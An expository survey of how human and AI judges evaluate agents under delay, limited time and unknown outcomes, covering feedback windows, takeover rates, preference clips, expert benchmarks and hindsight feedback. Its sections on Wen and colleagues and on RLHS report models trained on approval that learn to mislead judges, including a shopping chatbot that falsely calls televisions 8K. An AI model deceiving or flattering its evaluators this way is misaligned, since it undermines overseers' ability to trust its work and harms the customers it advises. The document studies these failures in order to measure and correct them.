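MacGlashan and colleagues, citing Knox's doctoral thesis, put the feedback delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, while Warnell and colleagues allow up to 4 seconds. These figures differ too much for both to be accurate measurements of how quickly people press a key.

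The two ranges mostly describe different things. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to people's reaction time, counted from the event the trainer meant to respond to. Warnell and colleagues made a design choice to assume that a press might refer to actions 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. Their range has to cover slow trainers, trainers who wait for the result, and trainers who have a whole stretch of behaviour in mind.

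The evidence behind TAMER's original delay density also comes from another kind of task, visual search. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that research on response times in search tasks of varying difficulty inspired the density. Finding a shape on a screen is somewhat like noticing that a robot has swerved, but deciding whether the swerve was a mistake takes longer. Li and colleagues describe the delay as the time the trainer needs to assess the behaviour and then deliver the feedback. On that definition, the delay already includes some inspection time and should grow as the judgement gets harder.

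Trainers may also be responding to a state rather than an action. In the dog experiments, many people praised a dog for being on the path whichever way it was walking. If a trainer approves of a state that has lasted three seconds, there is no single action from which to count the delay.

An evaluator can measure the delay for a particular task. After a short session, the trainer watches a recording and marks the moment each key press was meant to judge. The time differences between the marks and the presses give a distribution of delays for that person and task. Some marks will probably cover a stretch of behaviour rather than a single moment. The trainer's memory is imperfect, so it helps to do this within minutes of the session. The true delay is known exactly only when a program presses the keys, as in the simulated-feedback tests of DQN-TAMER, a successor to Deep TAMER.

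### Testing three windows

*Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, July 2026) compared windows directly. Poole and Lee trained a simulated agent to reach a goal by a prescribed route along the right-hand edge of an area and then along the bottom. Zones that the agent could not sense marked departures from the route. The agent learned by imitation from 10 recordings of people following the route and 50 of people wandering without reaching the goal. A human evaluator watched replays of the 50 wandering recordings and pressed one key when the behaviour followed or approached the route, and another when it strayed or seemed about to stray. The learning method used these key presses to make approved actions more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

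To allow for the evaluator's delay, Poole and Lee normally credited each press to the preceding 600 milliseconds. They also tried 300 and 1,000.

| Window | Episodes reaching the goal | Share of steps in forbidden zones |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 68.8% ± 46 | 12.4% ± 25 |
| 600 ms | 70.8% ± 45 | 9.7% ± 21 |
| 1,000 ms | 75.8% ± 43 | 11.9% ± 30 |

The agent succeeded most often with the longest window and stayed closest to the route with the middle one. Each figure combines five training runs with different random seeds, with 500 test episodes per run.

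Poole and Lee describe the spreads as standard deviations over the last ten evaluations and the five seeds, but the spreads for success match what single pass-or-fail episodes would produce. If 70.8 percent of episodes succeed, the standard deviation of individual results is √(0.708 × 0.292) = 0.45, which is the figure in the table. So the spread reflects each episode either succeeding or failing, and does not show how much the five trained agents differed.

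That difference determines whether the seven-point gap between the shortest and longest windows is meaningful. Chance alone would often produce a gap that size if the success rates of the five agents typically varied by ten points, but the gap would be convincing if they varied by only two. The results for each seed would show how much they varied.

The choice of window appears to matter less than some other settings. Changing how strongly the feedback influenced the policy moved the success rate between 51 and 71 percent, a range about three times as wide as the one across windows. The window may matter less because someone who presses a key because an agent is heading the wrong way is judging several seconds of movement. It then makes little difference whether the press covers the last third of a second or the whole second. An agent that has to learn the timing of a single action, such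 as when to release a ball, would probably be more sensitive to the window. The evaluator also watched recordings rather than an agent that was changing as they taught it, so the test is weak evidence about live training.

### Takeovers that come late

A key press that comes a second late still gives information about the earlier action. A late takeover loses more information, because the agent learns by copying what the trainer does after taking control. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) give the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid a tree that is right in front of it. It may not learn to stay on the path, in which case the expert will have to intervene again.

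Zhu and colleagues describe the moment of takeover with a simple model. The expert has a private sense of how bad each action is, written as a cost c*(s, a), and adds up the costs over a recent window of w steps. A takeover happens when the total exceeds a threshold α:

c*(s, a) summed over steps t − w to t > α

A distracted expert has a higher threshold than an attentive one and takes over only when the errors have become serious. Suppose each step off course adds 0.2 to a running total, and the expert takes over when the total exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 1, that happens at the sixth step, and with a threshold of 3, at the sixteenth. A sudden, serious error can exceed any threshold in a single step.

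The window also matters. If w is 10, the total can never exceed 11 × 0.2 = 2.2, so an expert with a threshold of 3 would let this slow drift continue indefinitely. A supervisor can therefore fail to react to a steady, mild fault even if they would have reacted to the same amount of error in a burst.

The delays in the experiments were partly deliberate. Zhu and colleagues gave the experts a target threshold and raised it as the agent improved, assuming that people watch a better agent less closely. They also saw unplanned delays, when an expert did not react in time, waited to see whether the agent would recover from a developing mistake, or took control too late to prevent a crash. Waiting is a decision about how far to trust the agent, so a trainer with faster reactions would not necessarily have taken over sooner.

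After each takeover, the expert rated how late it was on a four-level scale. At level 1, the agent had made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown. At level 2, it would have crashed within ten steps, had slowed down substantially or had missed a clear opportunity. At level 3, it needed help immediately, and at level 4, it had already crashed or the expert could no longer save it. Zhu and colleagues chose four coarse levels because people are poor at giving precise numbers, and they note that experts could also give these ratings after all the driving is over.

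The learning method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), uses these levels to compare short segments of driving. Segment i counts as worse than segment j if

- segment i ended in a takeover and segment j did not, and
- the threshold for segment i was at least as high as the threshold for segment j.

Segment i caused a takeover, so its cost must have exceeded its threshold, while segment j did not, so its cost must have been no more than its own threshold. If i's threshold was 3 and j's was 2, i's cost was more than 3 and j's was at most 2, so i's was higher. If the thresholds were swapped, i's cost was more than 2 and j's could have been anything up to 3, so the comparison is left out. When a supervisor steps in only for emergencies, a stretch of driving without a takeover is weak evidence that the driving was good.

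The method uses many such comparisons to fit a cost for each action, with the same kind of formula that turns a trainer's choices between clips into rewards. It also adds random changes to the expert's actions and trains the cost to match the size of the change. Without this step, agents on the highway crashed or left the road in 99 percent of tests. The policy then learns to copy the expert's corrections and to avoid actions with a high estimated cost, including where nobody took over.

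The comparison methods included HG-DAgger, which only copies the corrections, and EIL, an earlier method that also learns from the timing of takeovers. EIL treats the steps just before a takeover as bad and the rest as acceptable, which raises the same problem as TAMER's window. Zhu and colleagues tried marking the last 5 steps and the last 30 steps as bad. Treating the whole 30-step window as bad worked poorly, and so did treating everything outside the 5-step window as good, so they marked only the steps outside the 30-step window as good. The table shows results on three simulated driving tasks with human experts. "Ended early" means the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

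| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: ended early | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: ended early | Intersection: completed | Intersection: ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |

LfDI's advantage is large on the highway and small at the intersection, where simulated cars sometimes blocked the road whatever the agent did. The highway task also had the most takeovers to learn from, more than 2,200. The advantage comes partly from extra information, because LfDI also used unsupervised runs and the experts' answers about how late they had been. Without the unsupervised runs, 50 percent of highway episodes ended early. With the planned thresholds in place of the experts' answers, 58 percent did. Both figures are well below HG-DAgger's 85 percent,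 so the experts' rough sense of their lateness was useful but not essential. Zhu and colleagues do not state how many experts took part, so it is hard to know whether other people would rate their own lateness equally well.

A separate experiment isolates the effect of delay. A simulated humanoid body is too difficult for a person to steer, so a program with an expert policy decided when to take over. The researchers trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of expert data with different average delays. The average return was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. Early terminations were about three times as frequent with long delays as with short ones. The expert's skill was the same throughout, so the delay itself worsened the results, at least for this method.

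### What a falling takeover rate means

The takeover rate is an ambiguous measure of an agent's quality, even though takeovers are easy to count. Zhu and colleagues do not examine it as a measure of quality, but in their model it depends on both how often the agent's errors add up and the threshold at which the person watching takes over.

Suppose that an old version of the delivery robot makes errors in 40 of every 100 deliveries. In 20 of those 40, the accumulated cost peaks between 1 and 2, in 12 between 2 and 3, and in 8 above 3. A new version makes half as many errors of each size. The table shows how many takeovers each version would need, with at most one per delivery.

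| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| New version | 20 | 10 | 4 |

If a supervisor takes over from a robot 40 times in the first week and 20 times in the fourth, the robot may have become twice as good, or it may not have changed and the supervisor may have relaxed their threshold for taking over from 1 to 2. Relaxing the threshold to 3 would make an unchanged robot look five times as good.

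This bias probably favours the agent in practice. If people trust an agent more as it improves, their threshold for taking over rises during training, and the takeover rate falls faster than the error rate. EIL's highway result shows what can happen when a learning algorithm, like the optimistic evaluator, treats the absence of a takeover as a sign that the driving is acceptable. Its cars had the highest average speed of the compared methods, and all their test episodes ended early.

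The severity of each takeover helps show whether takeovers fell because the robot improved or because the supervisor relaxed. If the supervisor rates severity from 1 to 4, as Zhu and colleagues' experts did, a relaxed supervisor will record fewer but later takeovers, with a growing share at levels 3 and 4. If the robot has improved while supervision stayed the same, the count should fall at every level. These ratings depend on the supervisor's memory, so a second person could assign the levels from recordings without knowing which week they came from.

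Counting only crashes is a poor substitute, because an alert supervisor prevents them. In a simulator, an evaluator can let the agent drive unsupervised, as Zhu and colleagues did to measure their finished policies. On a real street, that may be too dangerous.

A safer check is to keep a copy of the old version and use it for some deliveries, chosen at random, without telling the supervisor which version is driving. Suppose the old version needed 40 takeovers per 100 deliveries in the first week and needs 20 in the fourth. Since the old version has not changed, either the supervisor has changed or the deliveries have become easier. If the new version needs 10 takeovers per 100 deliveries in the fourth week, it has halved the old version's rate for that week. Comparing it with the old version's first-week rate would wrongly suggest a fourfold reduction. The check works only if the supervisor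 cannot recognise the old version by the way it drives, and it requires using a worse robot for some deliveries.

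## Behaviour that takes long to judge

Counting takeovers works best when anyone watching can easily see a fault. When the delivery robot turns into a side street, the supervisor sees the turn at once but may need ten minutes of inspection to tell whether it was a mistake. A late key press usually reflects a sound judgement and only has to be matched to the right action. If the supervisor has only two minutes for a ten-minute inspection, the verdict is about the right action but is poor. Matching it to a different moment does not improve it, so the supervisor needs either more time or less material to review.

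### Comparing two-second clips

An early remedy was to show people less behaviour at a time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare clips of only one or two seconds, and each answer took three to five seconds on average. People could also mark two clips as equal or as impossible to compare, and the researchers discarded the pairs marked impossible. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers, who had asked people to compare whole runs, with less than ten times as much human time.

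Their agents learned simulated robot tasks from 700 comparisons each and Atari games from 5,500 each. The comparisons took people between 30 minutes and five hours. The researchers hid each task's real reward from the agent and used it only for grading. On the robot tasks, the agents nearly matched others that had learned from the real reward, while the Atari results were mixed. They also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. Backflips had no reward function, so the researchers could grade the result only by watching it.

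Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per second of footage. People needed a while to understand the situation in a short clip, and with longer clips their judging time grew roughly linearly with length. If a person needs two seconds to understand the situation and one more for each second of footage, they can compare 20 pairs of one-second clips or five pairs of ten-second clips in a minute. The short clips give four times as many comparisons, but the long ones show two and a half times as much behaviour.

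A person can see a robot fall over in one second. But if a robot takes a pointless detour on a twenty-minute delivery, each of the 600 two-second clips may show steady, careful driving, because no clip shows the whole route. The method adds up the fitted rewards, so a detour made up of good seconds also earns a high total reward.

Christiano and colleagues may have encountered a mild form of this problem in the Atari game *Qbert*, where an agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. They suggest that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. Agents did much better when a program compared the clips using the game's score, which fits that explanation, although the human result comes from a single training run.

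Discarding the pairs that people could not compare also affects measurement, because it removes the behaviour that is hardest to judge, which is unlikely to be a random sample of what the agent does. For the remaining pairs, Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. This assumption treats errors as random and equally common for every policy.

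### Accepting bad work and rejecting good work

A judge who passes or fails each piece of work can be wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is a bad piece of work that the judge passes, and a false rejection is a good piece that the judge fails. Their rates are

FA = bad pieces accepted ÷ all bad pieces

FR = good pieces rejected ÷ all good pieces

If a share q of an agent's work is good, the share that the judge approves is

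approval = q × (1 − FR) + (1 − q) × FA

A careless judge can still rank policies correctly if these error rates stay fixed. If the judge approves 40 percent of bad work (FA) and rejects 20 percent of good work (FR), an agent whose work is good half the time gets 60 percent approval, and an agent whose work is good three quarters of the time gets 70 percent. The 10-point gap in approval understates the 25-point gap in quality, but the better agent still ranks higher.

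Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the error rates stay fixed when a language model learns from human approval. Their models had about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by 2026 standards. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of one in that time.

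In the programming task, ten students who knew the language had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own inputs. Wen and colleagues knew the right verdicts in advance. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had determined the answers to the reading questions, and an average of 34 tests per problem showed whether a program worked.

The reading model learned from one signal that imitated people's judgements of the same kind of answer and, in a separate experiment, from another that imitated the general preferences of visitors to a website that compares chatbots. The programming model learned from whether its programs passed two simple tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs that way. Judges then examined work from before and after training without knowing which was which.

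| Task and training signal | False acceptance, before → after | All judging errors, before → after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the models were hardly more often correct than before. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than chance.

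The judges spent at least as much time on the models' work after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and their time on the programming task rose from 540 to 558 seconds. In each setup, between 71 and 90 percent of the judges made more errors after training. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, judges accepted wrong answers far less often, so the imperfect signal probably caused the increase in errors. The people who produced the first signal had no time limit, and false acceptance still rose by 24 points. However, the experiment used only one time limit per task, so it cannot show how many of the errors more time would have prevented.

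Quadrupling the number of judgements halves the chance error in an average. More judgements do not reduce the error caused by a false-acceptance rate that rises during training, and this error always favours the later version of the agent. Suppose an agent does good work half the time both before and after training, the false-rejection rate stays at 20 percent, and the false-acceptance rate rises from 40 to 65 percent. Approval then rises from 60 to 72.5 percent. An evaluator who believes the judges' error rates are unchanged will conclude that the share of good work has risen from 50 to 81 percent.

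An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between many quick judgements and a few slow ones. Suppose the evaluator has 100 hours of judging time for each version. Ten-minute judgements cover 600 pieces of work per version and show a gain of 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 3. One-hour judgements cover only 100 pieces, with a standard error of about 7, but if they are always right, they show no gain on average. Doubling the time spent on quick judgements would make the evaluator more confident in an improvement that did not happen.

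The evaluator can also combine the two by judging every piece quickly and a random sample thoroughly. If the quick judges approved 36 pieces in a sample of 50 and the thorough judges approved 25, quick approval is 22 percentage points too high, and the evaluator subtracts 22 points from the overall quick approval rate. Each version of the agent needs its own sample. In the example above, quick approval was only 10 points too high before training, so a correction calculated then would be too small after training.

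### An hour for each comparison

By 2025, researchers were asking people to judge work that would take a professional most of a day. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an experienced professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the same occupation compared and ranked unlabelled files, some by AI models and some by human professionals. Each comparison took more than an hour.

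The researchers tested seven models. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Grading one model therefore took 1,980 comparisons, or about one person's working year. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons.

Even with that much time, experts agreed with one another in only 71 percent of cases, while two judges choosing at random between two files would agree in half. The comparison was also not fully blind, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok, xAI's model, sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model could have let their opinion of it affect the ranking.

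Research takes even longer to judge. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked it to write a paper. The original papers' human authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one of the agents' papers got a 2 and the other a 1, and the reviewers rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

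The reviewers were the original authors, who had already done much of the inspection during months of work on the same question. Grading still took days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could cover only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unmistakably poor, and a second attempt at one question with another model and other software failed in much the same way. That is a good answer for these two papers, but it would not be enough for a paper close to the reviewers' own standard, where a preference for their own method could decide the verdict.

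Blind review at a conference is faster, but a reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question can miss serious flaws. In two experiments, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. Kirgis and colleagues add that papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. If reviewers accept one bad paper in ten, a developer who submits 20 bad papers has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

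### Quicker substitutes for an expert

Because expert time is expensive, evaluators often score agents' work with a program, which for code is usually a set of tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared this kind of scoring with a closer look at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or was of low general quality.

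METR's own staff did that reviewing. For a larger comparison, METR (2026) recruited four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, and said whether they would accept each one, without knowing whether a person or a program had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68 percent of them.

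METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68 percent, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34 percent of the time scores 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as strict with human patches as with AI patches. Some of their objections were minor, since they rated about 85 percent of the human patches as at least 80 percent of the way to acceptance.

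METR's figure is the share of passing patches that are bad, so it differs from the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of bad patches that pass. If 60 of 100 patches pass and 30 of those are bad, METR's figure is 50 percent. If the 40 that fail are all bad too, then 30 of the 70 bad patches passed, and the false-acceptance rate is 43 percent. The tests rarely rejected usable patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found a usable patch for only one problem.

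If the false-acceptance rate were growing, the gap between test scores and maintainers' verdicts would be wider for newer models. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, though the gap itself is well established for the models tested, the newest of which dates from September 2025. METR also notes that the agents had a single attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers normally can.

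For work that has no tests, the usual substitute for expert judgement is a language model. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one to compare GDPval files, and it agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, but they still recommend human experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the energy that AI systems use for such tasks, replaces the experts with a language model throughout its main analysis. As a check, three language models judged the same work, and any two of them agreed in 72 to 77 percent of cases. This does not show that the models agree with experts, since they may all overlook the same faults. *The Horizon Gap* lists a related risk among the field's open problems, which is that the signals used to train an agent and those used to measure it may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

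The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment could also send their drafts to AI reviewers. A reviewing program that was given only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made. It listed the most serious points among many minor ones, so the agent had little sign of which mattered. Both papers were bad, so the results don't show whether the program can tell good papers from bad or rejects everything. A judge that rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero, and an evaluator can find its false-rejection rate only by testing it on good work.

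### Reading all of a run or only part of it

A finished file or paper does not show everything an agent did to produce it. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge whole runs of work on a computer from screenshots and a log of each click and keystroke. Human annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction, and as a competent run that did the wrong thing when paired with the other. In one case, the instruction asked for a triangle in a logo but the recording shows a pentagon, and the colouring and exporting that follow look faultless.

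The collection has 1,373 items with a median of 121 steps. The recordings average about 12 minutes, but each took a little over three hours to review, spread over several passes, according to the company that supplied the annotators.

The table gives results on the 528 hardest items for two of the models. Each model judged the runs in two ways, by receiving all the screenshots at once at reduced size and by using software tools to open the ones it selected. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good runs accepted and the share of bad runs rejected, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent.

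| Judging model | What it examined | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Selected screenshots | 10.0% | 28.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | All screenshots | 19.3% | 43.6% | 68.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Selected screenshots | 34.6% | 24.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All screenshots | 38.5% | 6.2% | 77.6% |

The best score, 80.9 percent, is only slightly above Qwen's 77.6, but the two models make very different errors. An evaluator who used GPT-5.5 would underrate a good agent, while one who used Qwen would accept more than a third of the bad runs. An agent trained on Qwen's verdicts would get credit for those runs.

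GPT-5.5 did better when it chose which screenshots to open, about 12 per run on average, than when it received them all. Qwen did worse when it chose. The two methods also differed in image size and surrounding software, so the experiment cannot show whether selecting evidence is better than reading everything. Reading only the end is clearly inadequate here, since a judge given just the instruction and the final screenshot in a separate test scored 49.1 percent, no better than guessing.

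Lù and colleagues did not have people judge the same runs independently, so they have no measure of human agreement, and nobody knows whether 80.9 percent is far below what a careful person would achieve. Reviewers also removed 327 of the 850 runs that annotators had recorded as successes, because they could not resolve their doubts about them. Those runs may well have been the hardest to judge. All the failures are near misses recorded by people, but agents also fail in cruder ways, such as getting stuck in a loop.

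A person with limited time must also choose how much of a run to read. Suppose a judge watches four randomly chosen minutes of a twenty-minute delivery. If a fault is visible in only one of the twenty minutes, the judge has a 20 percent chance of seeing it. If it is visible in five, the chance is 72 percent. Random sampling is therefore likely to catch bad habits but miss a single serious mistake. One AgentHorizon run failed because a status update went to an organisation-wide channel, which the instruction had not asked for, but Claude Opus 4.7 judged the run a success.

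A judge with 100 minutes could watch five whole 20-minute deliveries or one random minute from each of 100 deliveries. The single minutes cover more streets and more kinds of weather, so they usually give a better estimate of how common a fault is. But if 5 percent of them show a fault, every delivery might have one bad minute, or one delivery in twenty might be bad throughout. The judge can distinguish these cases by watching whole deliveries. In the first case all five would contain a fault, and in the second there is a 77 percent chance that none would.

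Reading whole runs also shows how a result came about. Kirgis and colleagues learned from the logs that one agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. A judge who has read a few runs in full knows better where to look in the others, and can check every message sent or every file deleted across hundreds of runs. This kind of search finds only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of, so the evaluator still needs to have someone read a random sample of runs from each new version from beginning to end.

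## Judgements made before the outcome is known

A judge who reads a whole run still sees only what had happened by the end of it. In the case of the broken vase, a judge with enough time could have opened the box and found the damage. In other cases, the outcome has not happened yet. Suppose nobody answers the door and the robot leaves the parcel in an open porch. Whether that was a good choice depends on whether it rains before the customer gets home, and a judge cannot know that at the moment of delivery, even with maps, recordings or expert help.

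Until the outcome of an agent's behaviour is known, a judge can only wait for it or predict it, and the agent can influence the prediction.

### Expected and actual consequences

A foresight judgement rates an action by the consequences the judge expects. A hindsight judgement rates it after the consequences have appeared. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define a value for each, which in simplified form are

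foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, and U(s) is the person's expected gain if s is the true state. The person assigns probability b(s) to s after dealing with the agent. P(s) is the probability of s according to a model of the world that is not given what the agent told the person.

Suppose a parcel left in the porch is worth +1 to the customer if it stays dry and −4 if it gets soaked. Leaving it with a neighbour is always worth +0.5, because the customer has to fetch it. Rain soaks one porch parcel in five. The robot sends a message describing the porch as sheltered, and the judge who reads it estimates only a 5 percent chance of a soaking.

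| | Porch | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight value, judge expects 5% soaked | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Hindsight value, 20% soaked | 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 4 = 0 | 0.5 |

The judge prefers the porch, although leaving parcels with the neighbour is better on average. If the robot learns from such judgements, it can raise its score by making porches sound drier, without protecting any parcels. A persuasive agent can also mislead judges who have too little time, but here a judge with plenty of time to study the message could still be wrong about the weather.

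### Advice that pleases until the purchase

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advise customers in a simulated shop. Each customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so overpaying lowers the score.

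A large language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. In one version of the training, it judged them as soon as they ended. In the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the chosen television met the requirement. Training on immediate feedback raised the customers' satisfaction but pushed their actual scores below zero. One chatbot trained this way described two of three televisions as 8K when none was. The version trained with hindsight said that none qualified.

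The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the finished chatbots, half with each version. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate a regret rate.

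| Feedback used in training | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | Customer's score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings showed no clear difference between the two chatbots. The worse adviser was rated 0.05 higher, a gap of about a third of its standard error. After the outcome was known, the better adviser was rated 1.06 higher, a gap of more than five standard errors.

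Correcting the immediate ratings would not have solved this because, as with hurried judges, a correction worked out on one version of an agent may not fit another. Liang and colleagues found that people who gave higher immediate ratings to the chatbot trained with hindsight also tended to have done better, but found no significant relationship for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback.

The experiment simplifies consequence delay because the television's resolution was fixed before the conversation began. The customer lacked a fact that already existed, as with the vase in its box. The results would not show whether a customer bought the right television and disliked it a month later. The hindsight that improved the chatbot in training was also much like the information buyers received before their second rating, so a different kind of outcome would have been a harder test.

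Simulated outcomes also contain errors. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do less damage than a person's mistaken predictions, because the chatbot's words cannot affect the simulated outcomes and it gains nothing by trying to distort them. This protects against persuasion, but if parcels never break in the simulation, a robot that takes kerbs at speed will still be rated too highly.

### Judges who see the rest of the run

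Some consequences of an agent's actions appear later in the same run, so a judge can gain hindsight by reading on. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference this makes in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The results show what later information can add, but they don't measure how people judge, because all six judges were AI models. Three of these were decision models, which return a choice or a probability instead of text.

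Many of the chores have steps that must be done in order. For example, an agent has to heat a mug before putting it in a cabinet, but putting the cold mug away looks like progress when the agent is already at the cabinet. The researchers asked each judge whether an action had helped achieve the goal, showing it either the whole run or only the part up to that action. For steps that began a successful route to the goal, the average score from a decision model called JEV rose from 0.41 to 0.59 when it saw the whole run. The other five judges' scores also rose.

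In one run, the agent put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. JEV scored the steps as follows.

| Action | Run up to the action | Plus its immediate result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

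Seeing the immediate result, the mug safely in the cabinet, raised the score for the mistake, and only the later steps lowered it. Even with the whole run in view, JEV scored taking the cold mug to the cabinet above walking to the microwave. A trainer who waits a few seconds to see how an action turns out may likewise grow more confident in a bad judgement.

The 167 runs contained 2,849 actions, an average of 17 per run. Revealing the rest of the run moved each action by an average of 3.3 places in JEV's ranking. Revealing only the action's immediate result moved it by about two places.

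The question judges were asked mattered as much as how much of the run they saw. When judges saw the whole run and were asked whether the task would succeed after a given action, the answer was the same for every action. JEV scored steps that completed part of the task only 0.05 higher than steps that did nothing. When it was asked whether the action had helped, the gap was 0.36. Liu, Zhu and colleagues then trained a small agent on these scores together with the final results. When the judge saw the whole run, the agent completed 82.9 percent of tasks if the judge was asked whether each action had helped, and 69.3 percent if it was asked to predict success. An agent trained on final results alone completed 72.8 percent, so adding the predictions of success was worse than using no judge. The judge completed only 42.9 percent of the tasks when it chose the actions itself, so it did not need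 to be good at the task to judge it usefully.

These runs last at most 30 actions, and their consequences appear before the end. But a delivery robot's log ends at the doorstep, so a judge who reads all of it is still making a foresight judgement about what happens on the porch afterwards.

### A lead that becomes a loss

When the outcome is far off, evaluators usually rely on an early sign, such as the current score in a game. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, tested how often that sign misleads. They compared pairs of positions from eight strategy games and counted "scoreboard traps", pairs in which the position with the higher score led to the worse result. Between 8 and 68 percent of pairs were traps, depending on the game.

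Most of their work concerns Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build empires over many turns. A player who spends on settlers and research may trail for a while and then overtake a rival who spent on things that raise the score immediately. Under the standard rules, 26 percent of pairs were traps, and the share fell from 55 percent in the first tenth of the game to 8 percent in the last. The score was much less reliable when the end of the game was further away. Its correlation with the final score was 0.81 in 60-turn games and 0.12 in 80-turn games. An early sign that predicts outcomes a week away may thus be nearly useless for outcomes a month away.

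To find out which position was better, the researchers saved the game at each position and played it to the end several times, with the game's built-in computer players in control. They took the average final score as the position's value. They used a pair only if its two values differed by more than twice their combined standard error, to exclude differences that could be due to chance.

They then asked five leading language models to pick the better position in each pair. The models were right on 77 to 82 percent of ordinary pairs but only 26 to 34 percent of traps, while guessing would be right on 50 percent of either. Warning the models that visible scores can mislead barely helped. A small model trained on the replay results was right on 87.8 percent of ordinary pairs and 77.5 percent of traps.

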